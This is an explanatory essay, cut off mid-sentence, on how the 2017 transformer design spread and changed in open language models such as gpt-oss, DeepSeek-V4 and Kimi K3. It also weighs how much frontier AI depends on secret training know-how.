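# The spread of the transformer since 2017, and how much frontier AI depends on secret know-how

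## The transformer, and the difference between published and secret methods

The transformer is a neural-network design for processing sequences, especially text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google proposed it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and released their code with the paper. Most of the strongest general-purpose AI models still use the design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review whose advisory panel represents more than thirty countries and international organisations.

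### Before 2017

The standard tool for language used to be the recurrent neural network, which reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps a summary of what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each token, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and that token.

Early recurrent networks had short memories. To train a neural network, a program sends an error signal backwards through the computation and adjusts the parameters, the network's internal numbers, to reduce the error. In a recurrent network, the signal has to travel back through every step, and it tends to fade on the way. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced a network, now called an LSTM, with a memory cell through which the error signal passes without fading. The network also has gates that learn to open and close access to the cell.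 It could learn to link events more than 1,000 steps apart.

The LSTM dealt with the fading, but it still had to process each text in order. Step 500 needs the result of step 499, so a computer cannot work on all the positions of one training text at the same time. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but long texts fill up the memory, which limits how much this helps. Vaswani and colleagues set out to remove this bottleneck.

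Researchers already used attention before 2017, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrent part and relied on attention instead. Much of the rest of the design also came from earlier papers, including Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. The design was public from the start, and most of its ingredients had already been published.

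### What attention computes

Attention gives each position in a text a weighted average of information from other positions. Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic 2017 model). Learned matrices turn that vector into three others. The query encodes what information is relevant to this position, the key encodes what the position can be matched on, and the value holds the content that it passes on. The formula is:

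Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q is a matrix with one query per row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The superscript T turns the rows of K into columns, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is found by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results, and a large one means a good match. The symbol dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising the constant e to each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Multiplying by V then averages the values with those weights.

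In an example with invented numbers, the query at "barked" in the text "the dog barked" could be (2, 0, 2, 0). The vectors have four components, so the formula divides each dot product by 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
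| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The output is 0.090 × (10, 10) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) = (7.55, 3.35). The new vector for "barked" consists mostly of information from "dog".

Without the division, the scores would be 0, 4 and 2, and "dog" would take 87% of the weight. Longer vectors tend to concentrate the weight even more. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. The 2017 model used dₖ = 64, so scores above 8 or below −8 would be common. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one position, and the error signal passing back through it would almost vanish. Vaswani and colleagues presented this explanation as something they suspected and did not prove it.

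A layer of the basic model runs eight attention operations in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and then passes every position separately through a small feed-forward network. The model stacks six such layers on the input side and six on the output side. It also adds a position signal to each token, because the attention formula ignores word order. Later developers have changed several of these parts.

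No position in the formula has to wait for an earlier one, and the whole text is available during training, so the network can predict every next token at once. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so no prediction can use the token it is meant to predict. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) are very good at. A finished model still writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

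Attention compares each of a text's n queries with each of its n keys, which takes n² dot products. Each dot product takes about d multiplications, where d is the length of the vectors, so the arithmetic grows as n²·d, and doubling the length of a text quadruples it. A recurrent layer needs about n·d² multiplications. With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs roughly a tenth of the recurrent layer's arithmetic for a sentence of 50 tokens, but sixteen times as much for a document of 8,192. The quadratic growth hardly mattered for translating single sentences, but the 2017 paper suggested limiting attention to nearby positions for very long inputs.

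The paper's basic model trained for twelve hours on eight GPUs and scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from several networks combined and took about 23 times as much computation, by the team's estimate.

### From raw text to a product

A language model needs much more than an architecture. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their maker, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' architecture as a transformer based on the 2017 paper, but most of the long report is about other things.

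The team first collected and cleaned about 9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, removed duplicates, and chose a mixture of about 6 trillion. In the initial training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. It was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a final 100 billion that included many long documents.

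Post-training turns the result into a model that answers questions. The team fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to tasks such as mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues describe the last stage, deployment, in which a developer combines a model with a chat interface, content filters and web access, releases the product, and keeps updating it as problems are found.

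The main Olmo 3 run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the run's 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, some 46,000 times the figure for the largest translation model of 2017.

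But the $2.75 million covers only applying an existing method. It excludes the research that produced the method, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Developing a leading system from scratch is also a far bigger undertaking, and Bengio and colleagues put its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where know-how enters

People usually attribute AI progress to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues treat algorithms as whatever lets a developer get more out of the other two, so one method is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. In practice, compute and data also take skill, though this clean definition can give the impression that developers simply buy them.

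Efficient use of compute is the clearest example of something that a description of the architecture doesn't show. The Olmo team's 32-billion-parameter training run reached about 41% of its GPUs' theoretical top speed, after engineers added specially written code for attention and made the system save its progress without stopping. A team that reached only 20% would need about twice as many chips to finish in the same time.

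The skill in working with data lies in choosing it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which the company wrote after training a small model called SmolLM3, ranks data curation as by far the most influential part of the work. Intuition is a poor guide to which data will help. For example, scientific papers contain a lot of knowledge, but adding them can make a small model worse, probably because their narrow academic style differs so much from the varied text that models learn best from.

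A published algorithm usually has settings that someone has to find by trial. One is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. For the first stage of post-training, the Olmo team tested four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and kept the best. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to experiment because theory is less developed for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning.

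### Four kinds of knowledge

All this know-how is often lumped together as "secrets". It comes in at least four forms, and they spread in different ways.

Published knowledge is what a competent team could rebuild from public documents, such as the attention formula. The 2017 paper gives the equation, layer sizes, learning-rate schedule and hardware. But even this very open paper left things out. Its contributions footnote credits one researcher with testing "countless model variants", while the results table shows about twenty. Knowing which variants failed would have saved other teams time, but most of those results stayed at Google.

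Other knowledge is in files that the owner keeps private. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are released without their pre-training data. The developer knows exactly which data it used, and a copied hard drive or a change of policy could make that data public in a day. Trade-secret law protects such material only while it stays secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information that is already known, or that others can readily find out, does not qualify.

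Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily convey in writing. Hugging Face calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Its own team restarted a run after 1 trillion tokens, and it describes a subtle bug in the code that splits the work across GPUs. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Hugging Face researcher Tunstall says that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper. These omissions need not be deliberate. *Hivemind* (2026), which covers workplaces in general rather than AI companies, attributes most unshared tacit knowledge to ordinary causes, such as people being too busy to write down what they know.

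It is hard to say how much of this is tacit and how much is merely unwritten. Once Hugging Face had described its bug, any reader could check for it. The company also thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. If that is right, much of the know-how such a model once required is now in public guides and software.

Finally, outsiders can infer some knowledge from a released product. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many layers it has and how large they are, but not how it came to work so well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo model, describes open weights as only the final artifact of a complex recipe. Outsiders learn less from a model available only through a website, though a competitor can still train a model on its answers. The owner may try to forbid such study by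 contract. According to a passage quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), ChatGPT's terms bar users from many methods of reverse engineering.

Secret know-how includes both private files and the unshared skill of staff, and a developer can lose the two in different ways. Olmo 3 suggests how far a team can get without keeping any of this know-how secret. Its best 32-billion-parameter model scores 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trails on graduate-level science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. The two models are close, but both are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems that cost a hundred times as much. Although the base design has been public since 2017, the leading developers may know a great deal that others do not, in documents that no outsider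 has read or in the habits of a few hundred engineers. Or they may know little that is special, and mainly have more chips.

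## Which parts of the 2017 design remain in current models

Many developers now release their models' weights with a technical report, so outsiders can check which parts of the 2017 design are still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the report on a series of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes as transformers, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. These models still find relevant information by comparing queries with keys, and still alternate attention with feed-forward layers. But DeepSeek and its competitors have replaced nearly every other part of the 2017 model.

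Some of the replacements are now so common that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats them as standard. Its "modern" transformer has a single stack of layers, rotary position encodings, a simpler normalisation step before each block, and the SwiGLU activation function. The paper compares this model with a "retro" transformer that has the older parts restored.

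### From two stacks to one

The 2017 model had two stacks of layers because it was designed for translation. The encoder processed the source sentence, and each position could attend to all the others. The decoder generated the translation, and each of its layers had an extra attention step that took queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output.

OpenAI kept only the decoder for its first GPT model in 2018, and most later developers did the same. A general language model has no separate source text, because the prompt and the answer form one sequence that a single masked stack can process. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's two open-weight models of August 2025 as building on GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Motif 3* (2026), which reports on a 314-billion-parameter model, also describes a decoder-only design.

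In September 2026, DeepSeek brought back a kind of encoder to save computation. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers, with the lower 20 as encoder and the upper 20 as decoder. In an ordinary stack, each layer computes keys and values from its own input, so a prompt has to pass through all the layers before the model can start its answer. Here, the upper layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of the prompt doesn't have to pass through them. This nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. Unlike the 2017 encoder, this one has a mask that prevents each token from attending to later ones. DeepSeek based the idea on YOCO, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024.

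### Normalisation and the residual connection

A transformer layer computes a correction to its input and adds the two together. This addition is the residual connection, and it gives the error signal a direct path back through the network. To keep the numbers in a manageable range, Vaswani and colleagues normalised the result after every addition:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Sublayer is either the attention step or the feed-forward step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

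Current models mostly use RMSNorm, which DeepSeek credits to Zhang and Sennrich (2019). It skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

Here g is a learned scale for each entry. For the vector (1, 7), the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1) before the learned adjustments. The root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4). RMSNorm takes slightly less computation and works about as well.

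Developers also moved the normalisation to the start of the step:

x + Sublayer(RMSNorm(x))

Normalisation now comes before each sublayer, so the running sum x passes from the first layer to the last without rescaling, which makes deep networks easier to train. OpenAI used this order in GPT-2 in 2019 and uses it in gpt-oss. Motif 3 also uses it, with RMSNorm.

The residual addition itself survived almost untouched until recently. DeepSeek-V4 replaces it with hyper-connections, an idea that the company credits to Zhu and colleagues (2025). The model carries several parallel copies of the running sum and learns how to mix them:

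Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗF(AₗXₗ)

X holds the parallel copies and F is the layer. A selects what the layer reads, C distributes its output, and B mixes the copies. With one copy and A, B and C all equal to 1, the formula is the old residual connection. DeepSeek found that the original version often became unstable when it stacked many layers. It adopted a fix by Xie and colleagues (2026), which forces the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal. Motif 3 uses a modified form of the same method. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the residual connection with "attention residuals", which let a layer select from the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum (Kimi, 2026).

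### Position encoding

For its position signal, the 2017 model added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))
PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the token's position, i counts pairs of entries, and d is the length of the vector. Some entries oscillate quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this pattern would help the model learn relative positions, because shifting it by a fixed distance is a simple linear operation. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

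Rotary position embedding, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, builds the relative distance directly into attention. It adds nothing to the token's vector. Instead, it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, then:

(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

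The absolute positions cancel, so the score depends only on the distance between the tokens. Suppose that a query and a key are both (1, 0) and that each position rotates them by another 30 degrees. At positions 5 and 3, the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, the angle and dot product are the same.

gpt-oss uses rotary embeddings, with a published extension method called YaRN that stretches its context to 131,072 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 entries of each vector. This model uses the same vector as both key and value, so the rotation would also leak absolute positions into the output, and DeepSeek rotates the output back to remove them.

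Rotary embedding is common but not universal. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Kimi K3's full-attention layers have no position encoding. Most of the model's other layers process tokens in order, which probably supplies the missing information about position.

### The feed-forward network

The feed-forward network in each 2017 layer has two learned matrices:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

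The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduces it back to 512. Between them, the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Without a step like this, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Most current models have a gated version called SwiGLU, from a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer, one of the eight authors of the transformer paper:

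FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. One matrix computes content, and another computes a gate that controls how much of each entry gets through. Swish is similar to ReLU but bends smoothly. It turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27, while ReLU gives 2 and 0. The extra matrix adds parameters, so designers usually make the middle of the network narrower to compensate.

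DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss both use SwiGLU, though OpenAI calls its version unconventional because it limits extreme values and adds a residual connection. Developers have begun to replace SwiGLU too. Kimi lists a different gated function, SiTU-GLU, for K3, and Motif 3 uses a function called PolyNorm whose settings differ between parts of the network. DeepSeek would like chip and model designers to switch to a function that takes less computation, because SwiGLU's exponentials and divisions delay the matrix multiplications.

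### Sharing keys and values

When a model writes an answer, it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. The system stores them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again each time. This cache hardly mattered for translating sentences in 2017, but for a chatbot or a coding agent with a long history, it can take up more memory than the model itself.

Each attention head in the 2017 design has its own keys and values. The cache for one token therefore takes:

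2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

With 80 layers, 64 heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, storing the keys and values takes 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token. The first 2 counts keys and values. A single user's context of 131,072 tokens would need 344 GB, more than four 80 GB GPUs could hold.

To shrink the cache, Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019, in which all the heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Ainslie and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each small group of heads shares one set. With 8 key-value heads instead of 64, the cache in the example shrinks to 327,680 bytes (0.33 MB) per token, and the long context fits in 43 GB.

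The saving also makes the model faster, because the chip has to read the cache for every new token. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), a hardware study, simulated a version of gpt-oss enlarged to 5 trillion parameters. Increasing the number of key-value heads from 16 to 128 made the part of the attention time that grows with context eight times as long.

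gpt-oss has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 32 and 4, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

DeepSeek took another route in 2024 with multi-head latent attention. The model compresses each token's vector h into a short latent vector c and stores only that. When a head needs keys and values, it expands c again:

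c = hW_down, k = cW_K, v = cW_V

Each head has its own expansion matrices, so the heads can still have different keys and values. A small separate part of the key carries the rotary position encoding. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 576 stored numbers per token in each layer, against 2,048 for grouped-query attention with 8 groups. With 576 numbers per layer, the 80-layer example would need 0.09 MB per token.

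The GLM-5 team found that two published methods needed adjustment to work well together. When the team combined latent attention with Muon, a newer optimiser that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, it did worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 33.5 against 38.5 on a coding test. Muon rescales each update so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction, and it originally did this for all the attention heads together. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that treating each head's matrix separately raised the score to 36.7. The team describes the two kinds of attention as matched after this change, though latent attention remained behind on three of the four tests.

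The same team found that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit one Nvidia chip, the H800. GLM-5 had to run on other hardware, so its designers cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger. A competent team could rebuild DeepSeek's method from the paper, but adapting it to a different optimiser and different chips took experiments. Both fixes are now public. DeepSeek also treats the heads separately in V4.1-Flash, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this works.

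DeepSeek has since moved beyond its own method. DeepSeek-V4 returns to the 2019 design of a single shared set of keys and values, and also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. At a context of one million tokens, its cache is about 2% the size of that of a common grouped-query design. V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers and stores them at lower precision, which reduces the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token.

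### Mixture of experts

Much of the growth in model size since 2017 has come from mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model has many feed-forward networks side by side and each token passes through only a few of them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* introduced the modern form in 2017, but used it with recurrent networks. The transformer paper compared the two approaches on English-to-German translation. The mixture-of-experts model scored 26.0 BLEU, and the larger transformer scored 28.4 with a similar amount of training compute.

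A small router decides where each token goes. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a score for every expert, keeps the k highest, and combines the outputs of those experts:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is its weight. In gpt-oss, the weights come from a softmax over the scores of the four chosen experts. The model doesn't run the other 124 for that token, but they still take up memory. A mixture of experts therefore saves arithmetic and suits developers who have many chips to spread the experts over.

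Google researchers combined the two ideas of 2017 in GShard (2020), a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters that sent each token to two experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The French company Mistral made the approach popular among open-weight developers with Mixtral, which chose two of eight experts for each token. Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) proposed using more, smaller experts. If a designer splits each of eight experts into four and uses eight of the pieces instead of two whole experts, the amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations rises from 28 to about 10.5 million. Their design, DeepSeekMoE, also has shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same basic material.

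Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get more training and are picked even more often, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Early designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which conflicted with the main goal of predicting text. DeepSeek's current method, from Wang and colleagues (2024), adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still determine how much weight each expert's output gets. V4.1-Flash keeps separate corrections for text and images. Kimi K3 uses a different method, which sets the allocation from the distribution of the router's scores.

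| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 128 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 384 | 8 |

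Open developers have largely agreed on using many small experts and a router that picks a handful of them for each token. The four models other than Qwen3 use only 3% to 4.5% of their parameters per token. The survey of these architectures finds that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 follow the same main design but differ in details, such as whether they have shared experts.

### Attending to fewer tokens

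"Attention Is All You Need" suggested limiting attention to a window of nearby positions for very long texts, and this is now common. For a text of n tokens represented by vectors of size d, a window of r tokens reduces the computation for attention from n²·d to n·r·d. Each layer can then use only the tokens inside the window, but information can still travel further by moving one window per layer.

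OpenAI alternated windowed and full attention layers in GPT-3 in 2020, and gpt-oss does the same with a window of only 128 tokens. A windowed layer can discard older keys and values, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers and heads of size 64, the cache for a context of 131,072 tokens would take about 77 GB if every head had its own keys and values, stored at 2 bytes per number. Sharing them among groups of heads cuts this to 9.7 GB, and the windows cut it further to 4.8 GB. Google's Gemma 4 has five windowed layers for each full one and Motif 3 has three, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses full attention in every layer.

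A fixed window can miss an important sentence far back in the text. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company published in 2025, the model learns where to look. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier position s a score for the current position t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The queries q and keys k are small extra vectors used only for this search, j runs over the indexer's heads, and w weights the heads. The model then runs normal attention on the positions with the highest scores. *LongStraw* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a later version of Zhipu's model, selects at most 2,048 positions, or 1.6% of a text of 131,072 tokens. The indexer still has to scan the whole text, but its vectors are small, and 57 of the model's 78 layers reuse a selection from a nearby layer.

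Zhipu compared several of these methods before adopting DeepSeek's. It took an existing model with full attention and limited half the layers, in a fixed alternating pattern, to a window of 4,096 tokens. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5, and further training on 190 billion tokens raised it only to 44.9. When the team used a search to choose which layers to limit, the score after the same training was 69.6. DeepSeek's method, which the team tried on a different model, lost 0.35 points after training on 150 billion tokens.

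The result does not show that alternating windows are a bad design, because Zhipu added them to a model already trained to use full attention, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss with them. The GLM-5 report's claim that sparse attention is "lossless by construction" is too strong, since the indexer can miss a position that matters. In Zhipu's own comparison, the sparse version scored higher on one long-text test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (63.0 against 66.3).

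Zhipu also converted GLM-5 to the method using 20 billion tokens of sparse training, about a fiftieth of the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used for its own model. Zhipu needed less data partly because DeepSeek had already described the two-stage procedure.

DeepSeek-V4 combines windows, compression and sparse selection. In some layers, the model merges each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry and attends only to selected entries. In others, it merges much larger groups and attends to every entry. Both types of layer also attend to the most recent tokens uncompressed. At one million tokens, the largest V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K3 departs further from the 2017 design. In 69 of its 93 layers, it uses a form of linear attention, which does not compare all pairs of tokens.

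### What gpt-oss shows about a closed developer

OpenAI has kept the architecture of its leading models secret since GPT-4, so the gpt-oss weights offer a rare look at what the company builds. The model card describes a familiar architecture with RMSNorm, grouped-query attention, rotary embeddings, SwiGLU, a mixture of experts and alternating attention windows, and cites public work for each.

The least standard part is a small change to softmax. Normally, a head's weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Each gpt-oss head has a learned number z that adds eᶻ to the denominator and absorbs some of the weight. In the earlier example of "the dog barked", the scaled scores were 0, 2 and 1. If z were 2, the three weights would fall to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, which sum to 0.60. This idea was public too. DeepSeek-V4 uses it, and its paper cites both OpenAI's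 release and an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues (2024), who called the effect an attention sink.

With these parts, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, in OpenAI's own tests. A developer could evidently reach that performance without a secret architecture. But the model card is much vaguer about everything else. OpenAI describes the training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and the post-training as similar to that of o3, another closed model. Someone who copied the architecture exactly would still lack the training data and the details of the post-training.

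It is also unclear how typical gpt-oss is of OpenAI's models. The company knew that competitors would study the weights, so it had reason to leave out anything it wanted to protect. The weights are consistent with two explanations: OpenAI may have built gpt-oss like its main models, or it may have chosen techniques that were already public to avoid revealing its own.

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the designs of the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so a confident description of their layers would be a guess. Open models give only indirect evidence. In Moonshot's own comparison, its open model Kimi K3 scored 93.5 on a test of graduate-level science questions, between Claude Fable 5 at 92.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 still trails both overall. An open architecture can therefore get close to the frontier, but it remains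 unknown whether the closed models have the same parts or whether different parts explain the remaining gap.

### The parts and their origins

Noam Shazeer contributed many of the ideas in this history. "Attention Is All You Need" credits him with proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the original position encoding. He was also first author of the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper and wrote the papers on multi-query attention and SwiGLU. This suggests that a few unusually good researchers can account for a large share of the ideas. But companies that never employed him now use most of his ideas, because he and Google published them.

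The table covers only open models, so it leaves out any part that a closed developer invented and kept secret, unless someone else found it too. The years are publication dates, and a company may have used a method internally before then. Still, every major part of these open models comes from a paper or report that a competitor can read.

| Part | Origin | Year of publication | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
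| Scaled dot-product attention with several heads | Vaswani and colleagues | 2017 | All the models here, though only 24 of 93 layers in Kimi K3 |
| Decoder-only stack | OpenAI's first GPT | 2018 | gpt-oss, Motif 3; modified in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Normalisation before each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 popularised it | 2019 | gpt-oss, Motif 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
| RMSNorm | Zhang and Sennrich | 2019 | gpt-oss, Motif 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
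| Hyper-connections | Zhu and colleagues; stabilised by Xie and colleagues | 2025; 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 |
| Rotary position embedding | Su and colleagues | 2021 | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
| SwiGLU | Shazeer | 2020 | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Multi-query attention | Shazeer | 2019 | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Grouped-query attention | Ainslie and colleagues | 2023 | gpt-oss, Qwen3, Gemma 4 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | 2024 | GLM-5; variants in Kimi K3 and Motif 3 |
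| Mixture of experts | Shazeer and colleagues | 2017 | All the models here |
| Small experts plus shared experts | Dai and colleagues | 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Sliding-window attention | Suggested by Vaswani and colleagues; used in GPT-3 | 2017; 2020 | gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Motif 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Learned sparse attention | DeepSeek | 2025 | GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Attention sink | Xiao and colleagues | 2024 | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |

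## What the transformer's survival proves about secrecy

Google published the transformer's base design in 2017. Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, describe the transformer as "forming the base of multiple notable systems", and later models with public designs, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, have the same base. So the progress of those years did not require a secret replacement for the transformer, though this does not show that secrets matter little in AI.

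That last step does not follow, because a developer could use the same basic design as everyone else and still owe its lead to secret data or training methods. The earlier steps are also uncertain, because outsiders see only the designs that developers disclose, and the transformer may have survived because it suits existing chips and software rather than because it is the best design.

### A shared base and different recipes

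If all developers use the transformer, it cannot explain why one has a better model than another. The difference has to come from something else, such as compute, data or training methods.

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, reviewed the transformer's first five years for a talk to students. In an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, he said his "pretty pessimistic" conclusion was that nothing important in the core structure had changed, and that the innovations had all been in datasets, pre-training and various extensions. Code from 2017 would still have been roughly right. Over the same five years, language models went from translating sentences to writing essays and computer programs, so most of that improvement must have come from outside the core design.

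Secret know-how could account for much of the improvement in AI since 2017, but the transformer's survival doesn't show that it does. Part of the improvement came from compute, and some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish their data and training methods as well as their architecture. Measuring how much unpublished know-how contributes requires comparing developers that used the same amount of compute.

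### Designs that outsiders have not seen

A company that found something much better than the transformer would have good reason to keep it secret. Every publicly known design could therefore be a transformer even if a closed developer had switched to something better.

There is some evidence that OpenAI does not have a secret successor to the transformer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a room of students he would bet that another architecture is still to be found, one that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Dubach quotes the remark in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. It would be odd if OpenAI already had such an architecture, though Altman had no obligation to tell the students about it.

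The performance of open models is better evidence. Kimi K3, whose architecture is public, came close to the leading closed models on science questions in Moonshot's tests. If the closed models had a secret design of enormous value, they should have been further ahead. They did have a larger lead on other tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that K3 completed a multi-step cyber scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

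Neither result can show what caused the gap. Test scores also don't measure the compute used in training, so they wouldn't show whether a secret architecture had let a company reach the same score with a third of the compute. The survival argument is therefore strong for models with known designs but much weaker for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### How the rivals avoid quadratic cost

Researchers have published dozens of ways to keep attention's computation from growing quadratically with input length. The independent writer Gwern keeps a long catalogue of them and judged that, as of mid-2023, none had replaced the standard transformer "in more than a few niches".

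Linear attention is the simplest to derive. It removes the softmax, so that each earlier value vₛ simply gets the weight qₜ · kₛ. The query then factors out of the sum:

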